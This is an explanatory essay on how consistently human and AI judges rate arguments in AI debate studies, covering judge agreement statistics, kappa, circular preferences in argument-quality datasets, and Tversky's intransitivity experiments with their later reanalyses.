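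The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies, assuming that all judges in an experiment are equally accurate. The two columns are close when judges are accurate, so independent errors are then nearly the worst case for agreement. When judges are inaccurate, their accuracy barely limits how often they might agree.

Agreement rises above the formula when some debates are easier than others. Suppose that half of the debates are so clear that everybody gets them right, and the other half are so obscure that everybody guesses. Accuracy is 75%, as before. But the judges agree on all of the clear debates and half of the obscure ones, so they agree 75% of the time instead of 62.5%. If q varies from debate to debate with variance V around an average Q, the expected agreement is

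Q² + (1 − Q)² + 2V.

In this example V is 0.0625, which accounts for the extra 12.5 points.

Judges who make the same mistakes can agree more often than they are right. In the extreme case, if all the judges are right on the same three quarters of the debates and all fall for the same trick on the rest, their accuracy is 75% but their agreement is 100%.

Some of the mistakes in the debate experiments look like ones that different judges would share. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates that the judge got wrong. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which anyone else reading the transcript would also have lacked. In 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition, which other judges may well share. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument that a second judge might have caught. (The figures add up to more than 100% because a debate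 could have several faults.) Khan and colleagues likewise found that weak arguments from the debater with the right answer were the most common cause of error. Two judges of the same transcript should therefore agree somewhat more often than the formula predicts.

Opposing biases can instead push agreement below what carelessness would produce. Suppose two judges are each right on 75% of a set of claims, but one is wrong only on claims that favour vaccines and the other only on claims that don't. They never make the same mistake, so they agree on just 50% of the claims.

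### Agreement in the debate experiments

Michael and colleagues had only one judge per debate, so we can't compare verdicts on the same transcript. They ran more than one debate on some questions to measure how much outcomes vary. The average variance of correctness within a question was 0.15. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the sample variance is half the share of pairs that differ, so about 30% of the pairs of verdicts on the same question differed and 70% agreed.

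That is slightly less than the 73% that independent errors would give. If some questions had been reliably easy and others reliably hard, verdicts on the same question should have agreed more often. The researchers conclude that they have no clear evidence that the choice of question strongly determined the result. The estimate is rough, though, because most questions had only one debate. Each repeat was also a new debate with a new transcript, so the figure measures how consistent the whole procedure is, including the debaters, rather than how well two people agree about the same transcript.

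Khan and colleagues collected about 20 verdicts per question across debate, consultancy and their variants. They used agreement between judges to decide whom to keep, so their final 21 judges probably agree more than a random group of readers would. Figures from such a panel are therefore likely to be too optimistic for human judges in general.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges steered their own debates by asking questions, so no two judges read the same transcript. The study reports accuracy, changes of mind and calibration, but not how often the human judges agreed with each other. GPT-4o, judging the same claims under the same protocol, reached the human judge's verdict in 67.9% of the debates. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the people 70.1%. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed 58% of the time. Actual agreement was ten points higher, which suggests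 that people and GPT-4o found many of the same claims hard.

Giving the AI judge a human judge's demographic profile and COVID-19 beliefs didn't make it agree with people more often in debates (66.1%), although it became more accurate. In consultancies, where only one side speaks, the same change raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%, so a judge's background apparently matters more to the verdict there than in debates.

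In consultancy, a verdict can also depend heavily on an arbitrary factor, which side the consultant has to argue. Rahman and colleagues' figures for the different cases combine to give a judge accuracy of 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued against it. If two such judges met opposite consultants on the same claim, they would agree only about 41% of the time, assuming no other link between their verdicts, compared with 50% if both flipped coins. In a debate every judge hears both sides, which removes this source of disagreement.

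None of these experiments had a judge evaluate the same debate twice. Rahman and colleagues came closest, by recording verdicts before and after each debate. Mainstream judges changed their answer in 24% of debates and sceptical judges in 28%. But a debate is supposed to change some minds, so we can't tell from these figures whether judges learned something or were inconsistent.

### Agreement about whole speeches

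Examples of many people judging the same long argument have to come from a field neighbouring AI debate. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) analyses ratings of 631 opening speeches on 76 controversial topics, such as whether to ban anonymous posts online. IBM had collected the ratings to test Project Debater, a system it built to debate against people. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automatic methods produced the rest. The speeches average about 614 words, and 15 experienced raters scored each one from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that it was "a good opening speech for supporting the topic".

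To measure agreement, Sternlicht and colleagues took every pair of raters who had at least 50 speeches in common and calculated a weighted kappa. Kappa is the agreement beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the most that is possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its weighted version treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Sternlicht and colleagues plot the human average on a scale that ends at about 0.4, so two raters agree moderately at best. This is despite the wide range of speeches, from the output of GPT-2, an early and weak language model, to the work of expert debaters.

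The debate experiments also look less impressive when agreement is measured by kappa. If the two answers are equally common and judges' errors are independent, kappa is (2q − 1)², where q is the judges' accuracy. That gives 0.58 at Khan and colleagues' accuracy of 88% and 0.16 at Rahman and colleagues' 70%. These values aren't directly comparable with a weighted kappa on a five-point scale, but they show roughly how quickly agreement beyond chance shrinks as accuracy falls.

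Raters' scores can have a low kappa even when the raters rank the speeches the same way. If one rater gives three speeches 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, they disagree on every score but their rankings are identical. Sternlicht and colleagues found that the stronger AI judges ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-made speeches. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa with people than the larger Llama-3.1-70B, although the larger model's ranking was closer to the human average. Human raters may also disagree partly because some score more generously than others.

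Some AI judges, including Qwen-2.5-72B, agreed with individual human raters more often than the raters agreed with each other. This is expected if each rater's scores scatter around a common opinion, because a judge close to that opinion is closer to most raters than they are to one another. The result suggests that raters share at least some standard, but each pair of raters had few speeches in common, so the estimate of agreement between raters is noisy.

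The ratings can't show whether people's judgements are circular, such as preferring speech A to B, B to C, and C to A. A rater who gives every speech a number has already put them in order, with some ties, but might not have kept to that order when comparing the speeches two at a time. The raters also heard only one side of each topic, and they judged how good each speech was, not whether its conclusion was true.

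### Judges who already favour a side

That difference matters most when the judge already has an opinion. Prior knowledge should count when the task is to find the true answer, so someone who knows a lot about vaccines is right not to abandon a well-founded belief because of one clever speech. It shouldn't count when the task is to say who argued better. Research on how prior beliefs affect people's evaluations goes back at least to the 1970s, and Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Deans-Browne and Singmann.

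Rahman and colleagues found that judges who began with a wrong answer were less likely to correct it if they were confident before the debate. Of those with less than 40% confidence, 61.5% switched to the right answer, compared with 33.3% of those with more than 70% confidence. Judges who began with the right answer mostly kept it, whatever their confidence. Among them, 11.8% of the unsure judges and 13.1% of the confident ones switched to the wrong answer.

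We can use these rates to estimate how often two judges who start on opposite sides of a claim would agree after their debates. They would agree about 59% of the time if both are unsure, and about 38% if both are confident. Two confident judges who both start with the right answer would agree 77% of the time. These estimates treat the two judges' changes of mind as independent, and the number of unsure judges was probably small. Still, agreement below 50% implies that the judges differ systematically, because random errors around a shared view can't produce it. If each judge independently gives the shared view with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50%.

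This evidence alone does not show that such judges are inconsistent. Suppose two judges compare four arguments about masks, two in favour (P and Q) and two against (X and Y). They see the same strengths and weaknesses, but each adds two points to any argument for the side they already believe.

| Argument | Side | Strength | Mainstream judge's score | Sceptical judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
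| P | for masks | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| X | against masks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Q | for masks | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | against masks | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The mainstream judge ranks them P, Q, X, Y, and the sceptical judge ranks them X, P, Y, Q. Neither ranking contains a cycle, and each judge would give the same verdicts if asked again, yet they agree on only three of the six pairs. They agree on both pairs of arguments from the same side (P over Q, X over Y), but on only one of the four pairs that set a "for" argument against an "against" argument (P over Y).

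A debate always sets one side against the other. If prior belief works like a bonus for arguments on a judge's own side, judges will appear to disagree as much as possible in debates, but the same judges will appear almost unanimous when they compare two arguments for the same conclusion. A study of argument quality that uses only same-side pairs can therefore report high agreement without telling us much about how its participants would judge debates.

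Asking the same judges to rule on each pair twice would help show whether they disagree because they order the arguments differently or because they are unreliable. Suppose both judges in the example mistakenly depart from their own ordering 10% of the time. Each would repeat their own verdict on a pair 82% of the time, but the two would agree on only 34% of the opposite-side pairs. If carelessness caused their disagreement, each would also often contradict their own earlier verdicts. No debate experiment described here includes that comparison.

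Rahman and colleagues' accuracy figures for mainstream and sceptical judges don't show how often the two groups agreed. After debate, mainstream judges were right 71.1% of the time and sceptical judges 69.0%, but two judges with those accuracies could agree on anything from 40% to 98% of the claims, depending on whether they were wrong about different claims or the same ones. The groups' accuracy was also nearly equal before debate (64.2% and 62.0%), so a general belief about the pandemic was a poor guide to whether someone would be right about a particular claim.

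The simple bonus is also an assumption. Because it adds the same two points to the same arguments every time, each judge's verdicts still form a consistent ranking. That ranking could become inconsistent if a judge relied on prior belief only in some comparisons, such as when two arguments seem about equally strong.

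## Do people's rankings of arguments contain cycles?

Researchers find few cycles when they pool many readers' verdicts on short arguments. In two studies, about 4% and 1% of triads were circular, compared with the 25% that coin flips would give. But these figures describe majority opinion, and nobody appears to have published the same figure for individual readers, or any figure for full debates.

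The evidence comes from research on argument quality, in which people see two arguments on the same topic and pick the more convincing one. The researchers mostly want data for training software to recognise good arguments, so they tend to treat cycles as errors to remove.

### Building a graph of arguments

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, were the first to look for cycles on a large scale. They took 25 to 35 arguments, each 10 to 110 words long, for each of 32 topics on two debate websites. Each topic was one side of a question, such as the case for compulsory physical education in schools. They paired every argument with every other argument on its topic, which made 16,927 pairs. They compared only arguments on the same side to keep the judges' own opinions out of the verdicts.

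Five crowd workers judged each pair of arguments. Each worker had to pick the more convincing argument or call the two equally convincing, and give a reason. A program called MACE then estimated how reliable each worker was and which answer was probably right. The researchers dropped the 5% of pairs with the least certain answers.

They turned each topic into a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. If no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point, the verdicts fit a ranking. To test this, they built each graph one pair at a time:

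1. Sort the pairs.
2. Add the arrow for the next pair.
3. If the arrow closes a cycle, discard that pair. Otherwise keep it.
4. Continue until every pair has had its turn.

They tried three ways of sorting the pairs: at random, most reliable first and least reliable first. The reliability of a pair was

w = σ(Σ c_agree − 10 Σ c_oppose),

where c is a worker's estimated competence, the two sums cover the workers who agreed and disagreed with the chosen answer, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The factor of 10 makes dissent very costly. If all five workers have a competence of 0.8, a unanimous pair scores 0.98 and a pair with one dissenter scores less than 0.01.

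After ties were removed, each topic had about 400 pairs on average. The results per topic were:

| Order of adding pairs | Pairs added before the first cycle | Pairs discarded | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable first | 199 | 35 | 9% |
| Random | 84 | 42 | 10.5% |
| Least reliable first | 37 | 60 | 15% |

Researchers need to discard at most about 9% of the majority verdicts to make the rest fit a ranking. The minimum may be lower, because the procedure discards whichever pair closes a cycle instead of searching for the smallest set to remove. We can't calculate the number of circular triads from these figures, because with 33 arguments one pair can belong to as many as 31 triads.

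Ties caused more trouble. When Habernal and Gurevych kept the "equally convincing" verdicts and merged the tied arguments into a single point, they had to discard 132 of 503 pairs (26%), even in the best order. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports a similar problem with preferences between search results. Transitivity held for over 90% of triples when judges had to pick a winner. When judges could declare ties, it held for only 32% of the triples with at least two ties. This can happen even when judges aren't confused, because A may be too close to B to tell apart, and B too close to C, while the difference between A and C is large enough to notice.

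### Are the cycles just noise?

Cycles appeared much later when Habernal and Gurevych added the most reliable pairs first. They take this as a sign that poor annotations cause many of the cycles. That is plausible, but real circular preferences would also produce cycles late in this order. Workers agree most when one argument is much better than the other, and such pairs rarely create cycles. Real circular preferences are most likely to show up between close arguments, where workers agree least.

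Habernal and Gurevych also calculated a "transitivity score". If a chain of arrows leads from A through other arguments to Z, and there is also a direct arrow from A to Z, the score is the length of the longest chain divided by the length of the direct route. It averaged about 11 and reached 24, which they read as strong support for transitivity. But they had already discarded every pair that closed a cycle, so a direct arrow between the ends of a chain could only point the same way as the chain. The direct arrows existed because the researchers had paired all the arguments. A high score was therefore almost guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that people's verdicts are transitive.

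They conclude that convincingness behaves like a strict total order (a ranking without ties) as long as judges can't declare two arguments equal, though they later call this a working hypothesis. They used the graph procedure to clean the data, which left 11,650 pairs with no cycles.

Suppose workers prefer A to B by 5 votes to 0, B to C by 4 to 1, and C to A by 3 to 2. The cleaning procedure keeps the first two verdicts and discards the third, leaving data that fit the ranking A, B, C. The discarded verdict could be a mistake, but it could also be correct, if most readers do find C more convincing than A. The procedure removes the cycle in either case, and it would produce cycle-free data even from coin flips.

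### Two counts of circular triads

Two teams at IBM counted circular triads without first removing them. For *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), Toledo, Gretz and colleagues collected 6,257 arguments of 8 to 36 words on 11 controversial subjects. About 16 people judged each of 14,000 pairs of arguments on the same side by saying which argument most people would prefer. The researchers had verdicts on all three pairs in 892 triads. Of these, 96.2% were transitive, so about 34 were circular.

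The choice of pairs made cycles less likely. Before any comparisons, other annotators had looked at each argument alone and said whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech. Each argument's score, from 0 to 1, was the share who said yes. Toledo and colleagues wanted pairs with a likely winner, so they selected only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.2. The highest and lowest scores in a complete triad must therefore differ by at least 0.4. A cycle usually requires the lowest-scoring argument to beat the highest-scoring one, and the selection made that comparison easy.

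Still, the selection doesn't seem to explain the whole result. The majority preferred the higher-scoring argument in 75% of all pairs, and in 84% of pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. If the scores gave the true order, and the majority departed from it at random in 25% of cases for the two closer pairs in a triad and 16% for the widest, about 14% of triads would be circular. Toledo and colleagues found only 3.8%. The majority verdicts thus agree with each other better than with the scores, as they would if they followed an ordering that the scores measure badly. The verdicts are also fairly repeatable. When new annotators judged 500 of the pairs a few months later, the share of votes for each argument correlated at 0.81 with the original share.

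Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues (2019), in *Are You Convinced?*, found even fewer cycles. They took 1,884 sentences of evidence from Wikipedia on almost 70 topics and paired them. For each pair, ten people chose the sentence they would rather use in a conversation. Of the 1,899 triads with verdicts on all three pairs, 99% were transitive. Their data are also closer to debate, because in 2,622 of the 5,697 pairs the two sentences supported opposite sides. The researchers don't report separate results for triads that include both sides, so we can't tell whether comparing evidence across sides makes cycles more common.

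Here, too, the data cleaning favoured transitivity. Gleize and colleagues removed any pair in which the more popular sentence had less than 60% of the votes. This excluded every triad containing such a close pair, and cycles are most likely when pairs are close. They also removed annotators who agreed too little with the others or failed hidden test questions.

### What a majority hides

Pooling judges' votes makes the verdicts look more consistent than the individual judges are. The judge described earlier, who follows one ranking but sometimes makes mistakes, gives verdicts that look circular in 15% of triads. If five such judges vote independently on each pair, the majority verdicts are circular in only about 5% of triads, and with fifteen judges, in about 0.3%.

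We would thus expect transitivity rates of 96% or 99% from large groups of quite inconsistent readers who roughly share an ordering, so these rates don't show that a typical reader is that transitive. Real circular preferences could also have cancelled out in the pooled votes if they ran in opposite directions.

Agreement between individuals was modest. The average kappa for pairs was 0.42 among Toledo and colleagues' annotators and 0.33 among Gleize and colleagues', and a group of expert annotators reached only 0.38 on the latter task. But low agreement doesn't show that individuals' judgments contain cycles either, since each annotator may have a consistent ranking that differs from the others'.

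*Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* cites earlier work on search results in which at least 98% of a single judge's triples were transitive. So individuals can be very consistent when they compare texts in pairs. But whether a document answers a search query is probably a clearer question than whether an argument is convincing, and prior opinions probably affect the answer less.

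Researchers could look for circular triads in each worker's answers, which Habernal and Gurevych published, although the average worker gave only about 22. The 69 annotators whose work Gleize and colleagues kept must have judged at least 578 pairs each on average, so some of them almost certainly judged all three pairs of a triad. Neither paper reports such an analysis.

### Does removing cycles improve the data?

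If cycles are mostly mistakes, software should learn better from data without them. Potash, Ferguson and Hazen (2019) tested this at Microsoft in *Ranking Passages for Argument Convincingness*, using passages found by Bing. Five workers judged each of 71,840 pairs of passages arguing the same side, and they could not declare a tie.

The researchers grouped the passages by search query, such as "is coffee good for you", and compared two ways of cleaning the training data. The confidence filter removed individual pairs with uncertain answers. The cycle filter removed all of a query's passages if the verdicts on them contained a cycle. The researchers then trained models to score passages and compared their rankings with a reference ranking using Kendall's τ (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation, −1 for the reverse).

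| Training method | No filter | Confidence filter | Cycle filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.419 | 0.436 | 0.464 | 0.431 |
| Pairs, weighted by confidence | 0.445 | 0.451 | 0.458 | 0.455 |
| Each passage's win rate | 0.442 | 0.445 | 0.456 | 0.431 |
| Each passage's PageRank score | 0.408 | 0.411 | 0.392 | 0.399 |

The cycle filter beat the confidence filter for three of the four methods and gave the best result overall, even though it removed 61% of the training pairs and the confidence filter removed 43%. The cycle filter made the results worse with PageRank, a method originally designed to rank web pages by their links.

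This is a reason to use the filter, but it doesn't show that cycles are mistakes. Potash and colleagues also removed every query with a cycle from the test data, along with any query for which two ways of calculating the ranking disagreed. The models gave each passage a single score, so they couldn't have represented a circular preference. The experiment therefore couldn't have shown whether some cycles reflect what readers really think. The test queries had only 2.23 passages on average, so at least three quarters had just two. Two passages can't form a cycle, so the experiment mostly measured whether a model could pick the winner of a single pair.

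The 61% counts every pair in any set of passages with at least one cycle, so it can be high even when few triads are circular. A set of six passages has 20 triads. If 5% of triads were circular, independently of each other, 64% of such sets would contain a cycle. If coin flips decided every pair, 98% would.

The cycle filter had much less to remove after the confidence filter. The confidence filter alone removed 43% of the pairs, and the two together removed 48%. Potash and colleagues infer that cycles tend to come from uncertain answers. But part of the drop would occur whichever pairs were removed. Deleting 43% of pairs at random would leave fewer than one triad in five with all three of its pairs, so most cycles would break.

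Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, tried keeping the conflicting verdicts. Their model gives each argument a score and treats any verdict that contradicts the scores as noise. In a small artificial example with one cycle, it gave all three arguments in the cycle the same score. They also trained several models on the 2016 data twice, first on the cleaned pairs and then on one raw verdict per pair. With the raw verdicts, their model's accuracy fell from 79% to 77%, while the accuracy of a standard classifier that doesn't score arguments this way fell from 79% to 70%.

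The single-score model handles messy data better, as we would expect if the arguments have an underlying order. But the correct answers in both tests came from the cleaned dataset, from which Habernal and Gurevych had removed every verdict that closed a cycle. The raw verdicts contained ordinary disagreements as well as cycles, so we can't tell how much of the fall in accuracy the cycles caused.

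### Rankings that assume an ordering

Other researchers fit a model that always produces a ranking. Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, collected 41,859 verdicts on 1,271 arguments about 20 topics. Workers judged which text in each pair had the better logical structure, which had the better style, and which would be more useful in a debate. One worker answered each question for each pair. For each question, the researchers then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties.

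Gienapp and colleagues point out that nobody had shown that convincingness forms a total order, which Habernal and Gurevych had assumed. But Gienapp and colleagues also assume an underlying ranking in their own model, which returns scores no matter how circular the verdicts are. In their test on the 2016 data, a 14% sample of the verdicts gave nearly the same scores as the full set (a correlation of 0.92). Because both sets of scores came from the same model, this result shows that sampling works but doesn't show that an ordering exists.

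Their design would have allowed a direct check for cycles. They split the arguments on each topic into eight groups and compared every argument with all the others in its own group and the two neighbouring groups. A topic with 64 arguments has 4,032 triads in which every pair was compared, about a tenth of all possible triads. Many of these would include arguments from both sides, because each topic mixed arguments for and against. The paper doesn't report how many were circular. Because different workers judged the pairs, a count would again have described a group rather than any one judge, though without the smoothing effect of majority votes.

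Researchers still use these scores as a standard. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Bradley–Terry ranking of the same arguments as ground truth and fits another Bradley–Terry model to AI judges' verdicts. If the two rankings agree, people and AI systems have similar preferences on average, but their preferences could contain the same cycles.

Political scientists rank arguments in a similar way. *Testing the power of arguments in referendums* (Loewen, Rubenson and Spirling, 2012) used a Bradley–Terry model to rank arguments about electoral reform in Ontario. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2021), survey respondents compared 336 arguments about 12 British policy issues in pairs. In a separate experiment, the arguments judged more persuasive also did more to change other people's stated views. Scores from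 pooled comparisons therefore reflect real differences in persuasiveness, even if they leave out some circular preferences.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to AI debate. Thirteen students and nine AI systems debated government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Readers then compared two four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the one in which "Speaker A" argued more persuasively. Speaker A was on the same political side in both. The researchers collected 42 verdicts on each of the 231 pairs of debaters and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to them. All nine AI systems ranked above all the students.

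Individual readers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (0.188 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa), yet the ranking of debaters barely changed between groups of readers. Compared with the overall ranking, left-leaning readers' ranking reversed about 7 of the 231 pairs of debaters, and right-leaning readers' about 25. This stability is partly built in, since each group's verdicts also contributed to the overall ranking. It also doesn't rule out cycles, because groups with the same circular preferences would get the same scores. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes transitivity. They report results covering all 1,540 triads of debaters, but not how many were circular. Each reader made only three comparisons, which is too few to learn much about individual consistency.

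### What debate experiments leave unmeasured

No published debate experiment appears to have had the same human judge compare three or more arguments, or three or more answers to one question, in pairs. Rahman and colleagues' judges each took part in about nine debates on average, but they judged whether a different claim was true each time, so their verdicts can't form a cycle. Carro and colleagues asked some judges about a related claim that they hadn't heard debated. These judges' accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which wasn't statistically significant. This tests whether what judges learn from a debate carries over to another question, not whether their preferences are transitive.

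Even a judge who saw many debates on one question with two answers couldn't produce a circular triad. Each debate sets an argument for one answer against an argument for the other, so two arguments for the same answer are never compared directly. The shortest possible cycle has four arguments. If P and Q support one answer and X and Y the other, P could beat X, X beat Q, Q beat Y, and Y beat P. A judge who decided those four debates by coin flip would produce a cycle, in one direction or the other, an eighth of the time.

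Questions with more than two answers would let researchers compare three answers in pairs and check for cycles. If experimenters had kept all four answer options of the QuALITY reading-comprehension questions, six debates could have covered every pair, and the verdicts would have shown whether one answer beat all the others.

Such an experiment would be hard to run well. Debaters reply to each other, so the case for P would be different against X than against Y, and an apparent cycle might come from that difference. Fixed written arguments would solve this, but they would remove the rebuttals that are supposed to help the judge. The judge would also learn more about the story with every debate, and might use evidence from the first debate to decide the sixth.

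## Why might a careful judge prefer A to B, B to C and C to A?

A judge can apply a sensible rule without error and still have circular preferences. This can happen if the judge counts how many criteria each argument wins on, ignores differences that seem too small to trust, or sides with whichever argument refutes the other. The main experiments concern ignoring small differences, and use gambles and college applicants rather than arguments. Most participants made choices that fit a ranking or a mixture of rankings, but a minority probably had real circular preferences.

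### Winning on two criteria out of three

Suppose a judge compares arguments on logic, evidence and clarity, and prefers whichever wins on at least two of them. Three arguments have these ranks, where 1 is best:

| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Evidence | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Clarity | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A beats B on logic and clarity, B beats C on logic and evidence, and C beats A on evidence and clarity. The judge would give the same three verdicts every time.

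This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, with criteria in place of voters. The advisor described by Regenwetter and colleagues switched between rankings and had circular preferences only on average. The judge in the table applies all three criteria to every pair, so the cycle appears in every pass.

The rule rarely produces cycles. If each of three criteria ranked three arguments at random, independently of the others, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 5.6%) would produce a cycle. Cycles would be even rarer if the criteria tended to agree. The low rates of cycles in collections of arguments therefore don't show that readers avoid this rule.

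A judge who ranked the arguments by total marks couldn't produce a cycle. With 3 points for first place on a criterion, 2 for second and 1 for third, the arguments in the table tie on 6 points each. Comparing them in pairs by how many criteria each one wins produces a cycle instead of a tie, because it treats every lead as equal, however large.

Cycles don't depend on throwing information away like this. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes a more general rule, in which a person takes the difference between two options on each criterion, decides how much that difference should count, and adds up the results. The judge prefers A to B if

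φ₁(difference in logic) + φ₂(difference in evidence) + φ₃(difference in clarity) > 0,

where each φ converts the size of a lead into its weight. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, this rule is safe from cycles only if every φ is proportional to the size of the lead.

Suppose the judge gives a two-point lead √2 (about 1.41) times the weight of a one-point lead, instead of twice the weight. With the points above, A leads B by one point on logic and one on clarity, and trails by two on evidence. The sum is 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59, so A wins. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. This judge uses all the information and gives larger leads more weight, but still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

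Tversky expected people to compare options criterion by criterion when the options are presented that way. Candidates in an election can each present a whole programme, which lets voters form an overall opinion of each candidate, or they can take up one issue at a time. A debate in which each side answers the other point by point is more like the issue-by-issue campaign, so it may encourage the criterion-by-criterion comparison that can lead to cycles.

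### Ignoring small differences

Tversky's best-known rule has two steps:

1. If the options differ by more than some threshold ε on the main attribute, choose the one that is better on that attribute.
2. Otherwise, choose the one that is better on the second attribute.

Tversky's example of a *lexicographic semiorder* is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. When two candidates score less than three IQ points apart, the employer treats them as equally bright and hires the more experienced one.

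Suppose a judge cares most about evidence and scores each argument's evidence out of ten, but considers a one-point gap too small to rely on. When the gap is that small, the judge prefers the clearer argument.

| Argument | Evidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 5 |

The judge prefers A to B and B to C because the first argument in each pair is clearer and the two differ by only one point on evidence. But C scores two points higher than A on evidence, so the judge prefers C to A.

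Small differences can add up like this outside the laboratory too. Tversky imagines someone about to buy a basic car for $2,089. The buyer adds power steering, a good radio, power brakes and other extras, each of which seems cheap compared with the car. The total reaches $2,593, and the buyer would now rather have the basic car.

### Tversky's gambles and college applicants

Tversky designed five gambles to identify people who used the threshold rule. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, ending with gamble e, an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The average winnings rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Each gamble was shown on a card that gave the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky predicted that some people would choose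 the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better chance when comparing distant ones.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who usually preferred the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred gamble e to gamble a. They returned once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, with others mixed in.

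The majority choices of six of the eight participants formed cycles, all in the predicted direction. The first participant picked the bigger prize 75–85% of the time when the gambles were one step apart, 60–70% at two steps, 40–45% at three and 15% at four. This person therefore usually preferred a to c and c to e, but e to a. Another participant described doing exactly what the rule predicts. Asked whether this might lead to circular choices, the participant replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

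Changing the spacing between the gambles made likely cycles less common. Tversky gave 36 other students three sets of gambles in a single session. Thirteen met the criterion for a likely cycle with the original set, compared with six when the chances were further apart and eight when the prizes were closer together.

In the second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. They were told that intellectual ability was the most important but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which gave them a reason to ignore small differences. Tversky selected 15 students who seemed to follow the rule, estimated each student's threshold, and created new applicant profiles to fit it.

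These students then judged each pair three times. About 30.7% of their triads were circular. Tversky would have expected 19.9% if the students had a ranking but sometimes made mistakes, and 30.2% if they used the threshold rule. None of the students had noticed the cycles. One said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere," but found the rule reasonable once Tversky explained it.

Because of the selection, these rates don't apply to people in general. Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles could be produced at all, and the selection doesn't invalidate the later evidence about a particular person. But it makes a few chance results more likely to look like a pattern.

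### Do the cycles survive reanalysis?

Tversky reported that five of the eight people in the gamble experiment significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne showed that the statistical test was wrong, and under their corrected test only one person's violation was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of the original paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

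Someone who switches between rankings can violate weak stochastic transitivity, so Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequalities instead. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated at least one of them, but only one did so clearly (p = 0.01), and another was borderline (p = 0.05).

They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using an updated version of the original gambles, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as movie rentals. Only two of the 54 tests showed significant violations, both from the same student. At a 5% significance level, chance alone could produce that many. The test isn't especially weak, since in simulations it rejected about 77% of data sets generated from probabilities that no mixture of rankings could produce.

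They also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people, and found significant violations in just four. This is weaker evidence about individuals, because pooling can hide cycles.

In a published comment on this work, Birnbaum objected that the test used only win rates, not whole patterns of choices. Birnbaum also checked the assumption that each choice is an independent draw from the same set of rankings. If it were, a student's answers in two passes should be equally similar however far apart the passes were. For 15 of the 18 students, answers were more alike when the passes were closer together, which suggests that preferences drifted during the experiment. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) countered that nobody knew how often tests like Birnbaum's give false alarms, and that the results did not replicate within participants.

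One student's choices show why the pattern matters. In 12 of the 20 passes, the student preferred C to B, D to C and E to D, but B to E. Independent draws from a mixture of rankings would produce this cycle at most 31.6% of the time, or in about six passes. Yet the student passed Regenwetter and colleagues' test. Birnbaum cautions that the cycle may still be a coincidence, because there are five ways to pick four gambles from five.

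Birnbaum thinks the evidence for circular preferences is weak. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (2007), Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave 327 people gambles like Tversky's, but with prizes 100 times as large. They showed each pair twice to measure how often people chose by mistake. They estimated that only about 1% had truly circular preferences among the three gambles they analysed. Of the 183 people who answered most consistently, 77% shared one ranking and 9% had its exact reverse.

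The threshold rule also predicts other choices badly. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that 95% of people prefer a 5% chance of $4.25 (otherwise $3.25) to a 5% chance of $7.25 (otherwise $1.25), but that only 7% still prefer the first gamble when the chance of the higher prize rises to 95% in both. People who compared one attribute at a time would choose the same way each time, because they would ignore the chance when it is the same for both gambles. Birnbaum (2010) also found few people whose choices fit any version of the rule. Birnbaum suspects that if some of Tversky's participants did have circular preferences, the cause was an illusion that made slightly different discs look identical.

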